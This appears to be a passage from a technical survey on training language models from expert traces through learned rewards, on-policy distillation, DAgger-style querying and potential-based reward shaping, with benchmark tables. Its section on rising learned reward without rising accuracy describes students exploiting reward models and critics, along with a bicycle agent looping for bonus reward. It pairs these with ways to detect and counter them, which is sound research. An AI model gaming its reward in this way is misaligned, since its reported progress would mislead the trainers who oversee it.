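The revised experiments covered GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and the medical questions in MedReason. The students were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. R-AIRL did better than SFT in seven of the nine combinations of student and dataset.

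The experiments also varied how often the classifier scores a response. The sparse version scores the whole response once, the interval version scores it at several points, and the dense version scores every token. The sparse reward produced the best student in seven of the nine combinations. Dense training collapsed with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell to 38.4%, compared with 70.1% after SFT.

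The averaging probably explains part of this. If each response gets only one advantage, a single judgement of the finished response may be more reliable than the average of many judgements made partway through. For Qwen3-4B, correct responses outscored incorrect ones 84%, 74% and 87% of the time on the three data sets with the sparse reward, and 78%, 73% and 75% of the time with the dense one.

A learned reward is a poor substitute for checking answers when a program can do so. The first version of R-AIRL used a dense reward and compared it with ordinary GRPO on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt:

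| Student | SFT | R-AIRL, first version | GRPO with final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54 | 51 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 71 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 49 | 73 |

The learned reward did worse than SFT for three of the four students, and 17 to 29 points worse than the final-answer reward for all of them. GSM8K is easy enough that these students often find the right answer, so the results are weak evidence about problems they never solve.

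The classifier is also useful after training. In reranking, a model writes several solutions and the classifier picks the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a single attempt. A simple alternative is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no classifier. On GSM8K, with 16 solutions per problem from the SFT model, the gains in points were:

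| Student | Accuracy with one attempt | Majority vote | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | +8.7 | +10.3 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | +15.6 | +11.3 | +11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | +4.6 | +3.7 | +6.5 |

With the choice between sparse and dense rewards fixed in advance, the classifier clearly beat plain voting for only one student, Qwen3-4B. Weighting each vote by the sparse reward beat plain voting for all three students, by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

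The dense reward ranked Qwen2.5-7B's solutions almost as well as the sparse reward, but training the model on the dense reward ruined it. A reward can therefore rank ordinary responses well and still harm a model trained on it, perhaps because training leads the student to produce responses unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Token scores can also show where a solution fails, which is useful for diagnosis even if the training update doesn't use this information. R-AIRL located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy. In the first version's examples, the reward turned sharply negative at the first wrong step and often stayed negative for the rest of the solution.

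### A token reward inside the fine-tuned model

R-AIRL trains a separate classifier, but *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT has already learned a reward for every token. Its method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, extracts this reward and uses it to train the model further.

The argument starts with how a language model computes probabilities. After text $s$, it gives each possible next token $a$ a score $Q(s,a)$, called a logit. The probability of that token is

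$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{\,Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{\,Q(s,a')}$$

In inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL, $Q(s,a)$ represents the total reward to expect after choosing $a$, and $V(s)$ represents the value of the text so far. The reward for one token is then $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, the total expected after choosing the token minus what is still to come. Inverse Q-learning adds up these rewards over the expert's text and subtracts the value of the starting point. Each intermediate $V$ cancels, which leaves

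$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the expert's text, which is what SFT maximizes. The two objectives are therefore the same if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and there is no extra penalty on the reward.

The equivalence doesn't guarantee a good reward. If SFT taught the model to copy the expert's style, the reward will favour that style. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in a learned reward is at most proportional to the gap between the student's behaviour and the expert's. That proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with SFT assumes no extra penalty, so the bound does not seem to cover the reward they extract.

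The simplest way to use the reward would be to give each token its log-probability under the SFT model. But log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token can only lower the total, and the student would learn to write short responses. Li and colleagues instead compare the final SFT model with a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r_t=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

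A token gets a positive reward if it became more likely in the second half of SFT. If the halfway model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the final model gives it 0.6, the reward is 0.69. If the final model gives it 0.2 instead, the reward is −0.41.

The student then writes its own responses, and each token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, much as in the step-level version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike R-AIRL's averaged reward, this gives different tokens in a response different credit. (If the expert's own token probabilities are available, a trainer can score the student's tokens with those instead.)

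One example suggests that the reward can find arithmetic errors. In the problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. Li and colleagues changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, and the reward fell at the wrong digit while most other tokens kept similar scores.

The experiments, however, tested general instruction following and not mathematics. Li and colleagues trained four base models on 100,000 responses from the Open-Orca data set, first with SFT and then with the extracted reward. GPT-4o compared each result with the SFT model's. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where 50% would mean no improvement over SFT:

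| Model | Credit for each token | Same reward, one total per response | Credit for each token, no halfway checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

The first two columns use the same reward and differ only in how they assign credit. Token-level credit made a large difference for Mistral-7B but added only 0.6 to 2.2 points for the other models. Subtracting the halfway checkpoint mattered more, since without this step all four models did worse than after SFT alone.

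Dense-Path REINFORCE scores all the text the expert wrote, including any reasoning, but does not divide it into steps. It also starts from the SFT model and uses that model to compute its reward. This dependence on SFT could be a serious weakness on small sets of hard problems, where Deng and colleagues found that SFT made a 7-billion-parameter student much worse.

### Telling the expert's answer from the student's

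Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use only the expert's answers, not the reasoning behind them. Their method, RARO, is for tasks such as writing, where experts provide plenty of examples but no program can check the result. It trains a critic to tell expert answers from student answers and trains the student to fool the critic.

The critic sees a question with one answer from each, in an order that does not reveal which is which. It reasons in writing and then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were:

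| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Student's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Takes the student's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A critic that can only guess between two answers is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average, so it does better by declaring a tie. If it is at least 55% sure, it still does better by choosing an answer. Without the tie option, two equally good answers would give the student a reward of 0 or 1 at random.

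On mathematics problems, these rewards come close to a final-answer reward. If the student's answer matches the expert's, the critic cannot tell them apart and should declare a tie, which gives the student a reward of 0.6. If the answer is wrong and the critic detects this, the student gets 0. But if the critic mistakes a wrong answer for the expert's, the student gets 1, more than for a correct answer that ties. Training the critic alongside the student is meant to keep such wrong answers from being rewarded for long.

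Cai and colleagues used one model for both roles and trained it at three sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested it on 635 problems held out from DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. RL-Logit is a method that rewards the student's reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable. The table shows accuracy, with a standard error of about two points:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
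| None | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| SFT on answers | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| RL-Logit | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| RLVR | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

RARO was the best of the methods that don't check answers during training, but it scored 7 to 10 points below RLVR. The gap was smaller on Countdown, a puzzle in which the student combines four numbers to make 24. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 54.4% of these puzzles with RARO and 57.7% with RLVR. In poetry, where RLVR can't be used, GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter student's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time with RARO, compared with 5.9% with SFT.

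These comparisons do not show that RARO beats learning from expert reasoning. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues removed it for every method because RARO cannot use it. Their SFT baseline therefore learned to produce answers without the expert's reasoning.

RARO also does little for problems the student never solves. If every rollout has a wrong answer and the critic classifies them all correctly, the student gets no update, just as with a final-answer reward. The student would get an update only if the critic made a mistake or detected that some answers were partly right. R-AIRL and Dense-Path REINFORCE can distinguish between wrong solutions by their reasoning.

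### When the learned reward rises and accuracy does not

A student can exploit a learned reward, just as it can exploit a judge model. In R-AIRL's first version, the correlation between a response's average reward and its correctness was only 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B. A student can therefore raise its reward considerably without solving more problems.

To catch this, a trainer can hold out problems with known answers and measure the learned reward and the accuracy on them at each checkpoint. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the student is probably exploiting the reward model. The trainer should then return to the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and add the misleading responses to the negative examples. The trainer can also corrupt some of the expert's traces for the held-out problems and check that the reward model scores the corrupted versions below the originals.

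Comparing checkpoints is harder when the reward model is also learning. A score of 2 from the current classifier may not mean the same as a score of 2 from an earlier version, and a student can improve while its reward stays flat because the classifier is improving too. Scoring every checkpoint's responses with one frozen copy of the classifier makes the scores comparable.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a fixed reward model is prone to exploitation, and trains its critic continually on the student's latest responses. But a critic trained only on the latest responses can forget how to detect earlier exploits. RARO normally draws half of its critic's examples from a store of past answers. When Cai and colleagues trained it without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, apparently because the student was cycling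 through patterns that the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, and training stalled. The smallest student reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath without the store and 41.3% with it.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar remedy. It keeps responses from earlier versions of the student as negative examples for the critic, but updates the student only on new responses. With this change, the critic's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times.

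The share of ties is another warning sign in RARO. In a healthy run on DeepMath, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons after 150 steps. If the share reaches 100%, every rollout earns 0.6 and the student gets no update. This happened when Cai and colleagues had the critic give its verdict without reasoning first.

On tasks without checkable answers, the trainer needs another independent measure of quality. In the poetry experiments, the student's and the critic's rewards both fluctuated while the score on held-out prompts rose unevenly, so the rewards alone would not have shown that the poems were improving.

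## Scoring the steps the student itself takes

A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the student's writing moves away from the examples the model was trained on. If the expert is still available, the trainer can query it about each step the student takes, including steps that follow a mistake. Fixed traces don't let the student practice continuing after its own mistakes, because prompts like SRL's contain only the expert's earlier steps.

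### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a learner chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert gets into. Over a task of $T$ steps, that suggests about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes. But the first mistake can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may get every later action wrong too. The guarantee for plain copying is therefore only

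$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1.

On a 20-step task with a 1% error rate per step, a learner that always recovers makes 0.2 mistakes on average. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is about 2.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

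1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if a mistake is irreversible, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

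In a kart-racing game, a learner that only copied the expert did not improve with more demonstrations, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed how to get back to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that only copied it often got stuck up against one. DAgger recorded what the expert would do in those positions.

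DAgger trains the learner to reproduce the expert's answers. For a language model, this means SFT, which emphasizes the expert's wording. A trainer can instead use the expert's answers to compute a reward.

### Rewarding agreement with the expert's next action

Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ActionOPD*, do this for agents that call tools and talk to users. At each point in a task, their method works as follows:

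1. The expert sees the task, the tools and the conversation so far, and proposes an action three separate times.
2. The student writes four responses, each with its own reasoning and one action, which is either a tool call or a message to the user.
3. A matcher compares every student action with every expert action.
4. The trainer carries out the student action with the highest reward, which leads to the next point in the task.
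5. The update uses all four responses, including the three that the trainer did not carry out.

If $c$ of the $K$ expert samples match the student's action, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the action is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if it is valid and } c=0\\ 1+\lambda\,\dfrac{c-1}{K-1} & \text{if } c>0\end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues use $K=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Suppose the expert proposes actions A, A and B, and the student's four responses cover every case:

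| Student's action | Matches | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Valid, but neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Invalid | 0 | −1.00 | −1.31 |

The first match earns 1 and the second adds only 0.25, because three samples give a very rough estimate of how often the expert prefers A. The trainer then divides the last column by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, not over each group as in GRPO, so a small difference like the one between A and B stays small. But if two responses choose A and two choose B, the update still makes B less likely, so over time the student may stop taking a reasonable action that the expert sometimes takes.

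Tool calls match only if they name the same tool. A program compares the arguments, ignoring differences such as their order, and a language model judges any that remain. For messages, the model compares intent and facts, so two ways of telling a customer that a basic-economy ticket can't be changed count as the same action. The matcher ignores the reasoning and treats doubtful cases as non-matches.

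As in SRL, each rollout covers one step, so the method credits each step separately. If all four responses earn the same reward, the trainer skips the update for that step and continues the task. A student that never matches the expert can therefore learn only to avoid invalid actions. To learn more, it must sometimes match the expert at a step, but it doesn't have to solve a whole task. The method doesn't use a final-answer reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not require the expert to have solved the training tasks.

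### What ActionOPD improves

Yuan and colleagues trained two students with each of two experts on 6,697 tool-use tasks. They tested the students on four benchmarks that played no part in training: BFCL, ToolSandbox, AppWorld and τ²-bench. The table shows the average score over the four:

| Student | Before training | Expert: Qwen3.7-Flash | Expert: DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
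| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

The gains range from 3.3 to 6.9 points. With the stronger expert, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 4-billion-parameter student outscored the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Both students still scored far below the experts' 65.6 and 71.2. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the smaller student rose from 2.6% to 6.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.8%.

In one example, a phone customer needed service restored after an unpaid bill. The untrained student promised to restore it but never called the tool that reactivates the line. The trained student made an invalid call, recovered from it, reactivated the line and told the customer how to reseat the SIM card. It solved this task in two of four attempts, up from none before training. Yuan and colleagues picked the example because the student had improved on it, so it doesn't show how common such recoveries are.

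A separate experiment compared ActionOPD with other ways of using an expert, and with simpler versions of itself. The student was Qwen3-4B, the expert was Qwen3-32B, and both training and testing used customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted 100 held-out tasks four times. These are averages over three domains:

| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
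| None | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| SFT on the expert's successful trajectories | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| Token-level distillation | 39.6% | 17.5% |
| ActionOPD | 40.0% | 14.2% |
| ActionOPD, reward for any valid action | 30.8% | 10.0% |
| ActionOPD, no bonus for extra matches | 36.9% | 14.2% |
| ActionOPD, random choice of action to carry out | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| The expert itself | 44.2% | 20.0% |

ActionOPD had the highest success rate of the trained students, but its lead over token-level distillation was only 0.4 points. It succeeded in 160 of the 400 attempts, compared with 157. It was also the least consistent of the three main methods. The SFT student solved 19 tasks in all four attempts, compared with 14 for ActionOPD, and four of the five extra tasks were in the telecom domain. Yuan and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not give the methods equal computation. ActionOPD's practical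 advantage is therefore that it does about as well as the others with less input from the expert, which only has to propose actions.

Training with the validity-only reward, which gives 1 to any valid action and −1 to an invalid one, raised the student's score by 1.6 points over the untrained student, compared with 10.8 points for the full reward. Most of the improvement therefore depended on comparing actions with the expert's. The validity-only reward also produced fewer updates, because four valid actions always score the same.

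Carrying out a random candidate action instead of the best of four lowered performance by 2.5 points. Choosing the best keeps the student on more promising paths, but the student would follow those paths less often on its own. In this experiment, the benefit seems to have outweighed the extra mismatch with the student's own behavior.

Yuan and colleagues name three limits. An action that matches the expert's can still be wrong, so the student can learn the expert's mistakes. The matcher also makes errors. And when many different actions are reasonable, three expert samples and four student responses may contain few matches.

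### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea at the finest possible grain, with each token as a step. The student writes a response, the expert reads it, and token $y_t$ earns

$$r_t=\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has written so far, and $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the expert's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the student writes "100 ÷ 5 = 25", having given "25" a probability of 0.5. If the expert gives it 0.001, the reward is −6.2. If the student writes "20" with a probability of 0.3 and the expert gives it 0.99, the reward is 1.2.

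The trainer uses this reward directly as the token's advantage, so it doesn't need a group of rollouts, and a response with a wrong final answer still produces an update. The expert doesn't have to write anything.

In principle, a token should also get credit for its effect on later rewards. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, explain why most implementations leave this out. Counting only the immediate reward biases the update but makes it much less noisy. In the worst case, doubling the length of a response multiplies the variance by 4 with immediate rewards alone and by 16 when later rewards are included.

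The method needs the expert's probability for each token the student wrote, so the two models must divide text into tokens the same way. If they split the marker that opens a reasoning section differently, the expert will assign a very low probability to the student's first fragment, and the student will lose reward for text that means the same thing. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the expert. On-policy distillation raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4, and ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised it to 40.7. Most of the second gain came from solving five more problems on AIME 2024, so its size is uncertain.

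### When the expert's probabilities mislead

The reward covers only tokens that the student actually writes. If the expert strongly prefers "20" but the student almost never writes it, training can penalize "25" many times without ever rewarding "20". Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that the problem goes further. In a simplified model of a single position, the change in a sampled token's probability is roughly proportional to

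$$|r_t|\;p\,(1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the student's current probability for that token. Suppose the expert gives "25" a probability of 0.001. If the student gives it 0.5, the product is about 0.8. If the student gives it 0.99, the product is about 0.0007. An error the student is sure of therefore changes roughly a thousand times less per update than one it is unsure of.

All positions in a model share the same parameters, so an update at one position affects the others. When Zhang and colleagues updated a single position, the probability of the token there nearly always moved in the direction of its reward, but in ordinary training it did so only about half the time. In one batch, a single end-of-text token with a reward of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another.

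These results help explain why a round of SFT beforehand is useful, since it raises the probability of the tokens the expert prefers. Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss to the forward KL divergence at positions where the student gives those tokens little probability. This loss weights each token by the expert's probability, so the student learns "20" even if it never samples it. The change raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, across three sizes of Qwen3.

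The expert can also give poor guidance after the student makes a mistake. It predicts what comes next in a text that already contains an error, and a plausible continuation may carry the error forward. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the expert's probabilities at such points as a mixture of two tendencies, to continue the failed reasoning and to turn back. Repetition causes a related problem. Once the student has written the same sentence several times, the expert also predicts another repetition, so the rewards stay near zero while the response makes no progress. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement".

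This matters most for problems the student can't solve. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it solved at most three-quarters of the time, with Qwen3-4B as the expert. Five comparable versions of on-policy distillation all lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the expert's. Three further configurations also did worse, and with them included, the pattern is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0078$). However, one of those three used a final-answer reward and no expert, and another imitated reference solutions, so neither was on-policy distillation.

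The size of the loss is very uncertain. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained model's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The same training code raised a 0.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a bug probably doesn't explain the loss. On-policy distillation seems to work better when most of what the student writes is correct, which seriously limits its use on problems where final-answer rewards fail.

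*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on the student's whole response when the student succeeds, but only on the text up to a cutoff when the student fails. The cutoff is meant to estimate where the expert's guidance starts to deteriorate.

An expert may also be no better than the student at a particular task. *ECOD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,400 matched WebShop cases with eight attempts each, and in 62.6% of them the expert succeeded no more often than the student. The method gives the expert more influence on tasks where it has a clear advantage, and applies the expert's feedback only to failed attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that also trained with GRPO succeeded on 74.2% of unfamiliar household tasks with this method, compared with 71.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation. On WebShop the difference was negligible (68.5% compared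 with 68.3%).

### Letting the student see the solution

On-policy distillation doesn't need a second model if the trainer has expert traces. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the same model as student and teacher. The student is given only the problem, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, is also given a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem its own way. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's response, without writing a solution itself, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

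In the counting problem, the student might write "33 + 20 + 6". A copy of the student given the expert's "33 + 20 − 6" would probably assign the second plus sign a low probability, and the student would learn to avoid it at that point. The expert trace provides feedback on the student's own text without numbered steps or a rule for comparing them. The two copies share a vocabulary, so there are no token mismatches.

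Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best result in 500 steps | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
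| Self-distillation, best result in 100 steps | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Accuracy fell when the students were trained to imitate the solutions, but rose when the same solutions were used to score the students' own steps. The comparison with GRPO is less clear. Choosing the best result after seeing the test scores inflates the results of both methods. After a fixed 100 training steps, self-distillation beat GRPO's best result only for the smallest model, by almost five points.

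Training Qwen3-1.7B with forward KL divergence as the loss raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while reverse KL divergence, on which the log-ratio reward is based, lowered it to 35.0%. The two copies' predictions differed more on connecting words than on numbers and operators, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. Scoring the first 4,096 tokens of a response worked no better overall than scoring the first 1,024.

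Self-distillation depends on the student understanding the solution well enough to use it. When Yang and colleagues put a full worked solution in their untrained student's prompt, the student solved 17.5% of the 57 problems it had never solved without one, and 75% of those it had solved occasionally. A copy of the student that can't solve a problem even after reading the solution is probably unreliable at scoring another attempt. This again favours problems at the edge of the student's ability over those well beyond it.

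The reference solution also needs to come from outside the student. In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried replacing it with the student's own correct rollouts, and all five versions did worse than plain GRPO. They argue that when correct rollouts solve a problem in different ways, the student learns an average of them, which may not be a workable solution. They got better results when they used the gap between the two copies only to set how strongly GRPO adjusts each token, and let the final-answer reward set the direction.

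Yuan and colleagues tested self-distillation with whole actions as the unit. The expert was the same Qwen3-4B model as the student, but it also saw the customer's private goals and the reference actions. Training raised the student's success rate on held-out τ²-bench tasks from 29.2% to 34.0%, even though the student didn't see that information. Training with the 32-billion-parameter expert had raised it to 40.0%, so the extra information made up for only part of the difference between the experts.

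### Expert text as an extra loss

Expert responses can also supervise the student during reinforcement learning without becoming part of the reward. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents of 5 to 50 million parameters, trained from scratch. An agent first learns by SFT from a large model's successful trajectories, then trains on its own attempts with PPO and a reward from the environment.

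During this second stage, Sorokin and colleagues add two kinds of supervision. One penalizes the agent when the language in its responses drifts from that of a frozen copy saved after SFT. The other periodically repeats supervised training on the expert's recorded responses, with a penalty that keeps the agent's choice of actions from changing much. ZeroHero takes expert responses only from the expert's own trajectories, whereas DAgger asks the expert about situations the agent has reached. In ZeroHero, only the environment judges the agent's actions.

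The added supervision had mixed effects in the three text environments:

| Environment | Measure | PPO alone | With expert supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Shopping tasks completed | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Crafter, a survival game | Achievements out of 22 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Alfworld-Dialogue | Household tasks completed | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The Alfworld-Dialogue result comes from 60 validation tasks, so the drop is six tasks. The expert's responses may have held back an agent that had already surpassed the expert. On separate test tasks, agents trained with PPO alone averaged 74.4%, compared with the expert's 67.9%. But Crafter doesn't fit this explanation, because the agent surpassed its expert there too and still benefited from the supervision.

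Expert supervision may improve the agent's language more than its decisions. On 64 Crafter prompts, the agent trained with PPO alone repeated the label that introduces its action in 72% of responses, while the agent that also had expert supervision did so in 3%. The PPO-only agent had trained for almost twice as long, which could account for some of the difference. Sorokin and colleagues did not measure whether the supervised agent's explanations made more sense.

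## Combining step rewards with final-answer rewards

When a program can check the answer, a trainer can use both step rewards and final-answer rewards, but the two may disagree, as they seem to have done in ZeroHero's household tasks. The trainer can add the two rewards together, use the final answer to decide when step scores count, use one reward after the other, or start with the expert's guidance and gradually remove it.

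### Adding the rewards together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = wS + (1-w)C$$

Here $S$ is the step score (from 0 to 1), $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the weight on the step score.

Suppose the student writes two rollouts for the counting problem. The first copies the expert's counts of 33, 20 and 6, then adds all three and answers 59. The second notices that every run of 15 numbers contains 7 multiples of 3 or 5. The six runs up to 90 therefore contain 42, the numbers from 91 to 100 contain 5 more, and the answer is 47. If the scorer checks only the three counts, the first rollout has a perfect step score and the second scores 0:

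| Rollout | Step score | Reward at $w=0.9$ | Reward at $w=0.5$ | Reward at $w=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's steps, wrong answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another route, correct answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With 90% of the weight on steps, a wrong rollout with a perfect step score earns nine times as much as a correct rollout with a step score of zero. At this weight, a wrong rollout earns more than a correct one whenever its step score is more than 0.11 higher. If the weight on steps is below 50%, a correct rollout always earns more than a wrong one.

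Under GRPO, the exact weight matters less than which rollouts score higher. If a group contains four rollouts of each kind, the wrong ones get an advantage of 1 and the correct ones get −1, whether the weight is 0.9 or 0.51.

Even when step scores have a weight below 50%, GRPO can penalize correct answers if every rollout in the group is correct. Suppose four correct rollouts follow the expert and four use runs of 15. Only their step scores differ, so GRPO gives the second four an advantage of −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this happens even at a weight of 1%. Giving every correct answer full reward and using step scores only as partial credit for wrong answers avoids the problem.

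*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that adding GRPO with a final-answer reward to on-policy distillation brings only marginal gains, because that reward gives much coarser feedback than the expert's score for every token.

### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses a trainer can safely add to a reward. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their paper, describes an earlier experiment that rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point because it could collect the bonus again on every lap.

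Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far. A step from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ earns the bonus

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Over a response of $T$ steps, the bonuses add up to

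$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If every finished response has a potential of 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the problem. The bonus therefore changes the total reward of every response to that problem by the same amount, so it does not change which response is best.

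In the counting problem, the potential could be the share of the expert's four steps that the student has matched so far. With $\gamma=1$, the two rollouts would earn:

| Rollout | First three steps | Finishing the response | Final-answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's steps, wrong answer | 0.25 each | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Another route, correct answer | 0 each | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first rollout gains reward for its progress, then loses all of it at the end. The bicycle would likewise lose on the way back any reward it had gained on the way out.

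The same argument applies partway through a response. From state $s$, the bonus lowers the best achievable future reward by $\Phi(s)$ whichever step comes next, so the ranking of the possible next steps doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may change the best behaviour unless the trainer knows more about the task.

The guarantee usually doesn't cover rewards for similarity to an expert. SRL's text score, for instance, rewards each matching step and never subtracts that reward later, so a rollout that resembles the expert ends with a higher total. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory earns the most reward, while a bonus the student can earn at every step may favour longer trajectories.

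A trainer could turn similarity into a potential, as in the table, but would have to reset it to zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in finite-length tasks. If the reward model learns alongside the student, its scores for the same state keep changing. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential for this reason. An earlier result by Devlin and Kudenko allows the potential to change, but it doesn't cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

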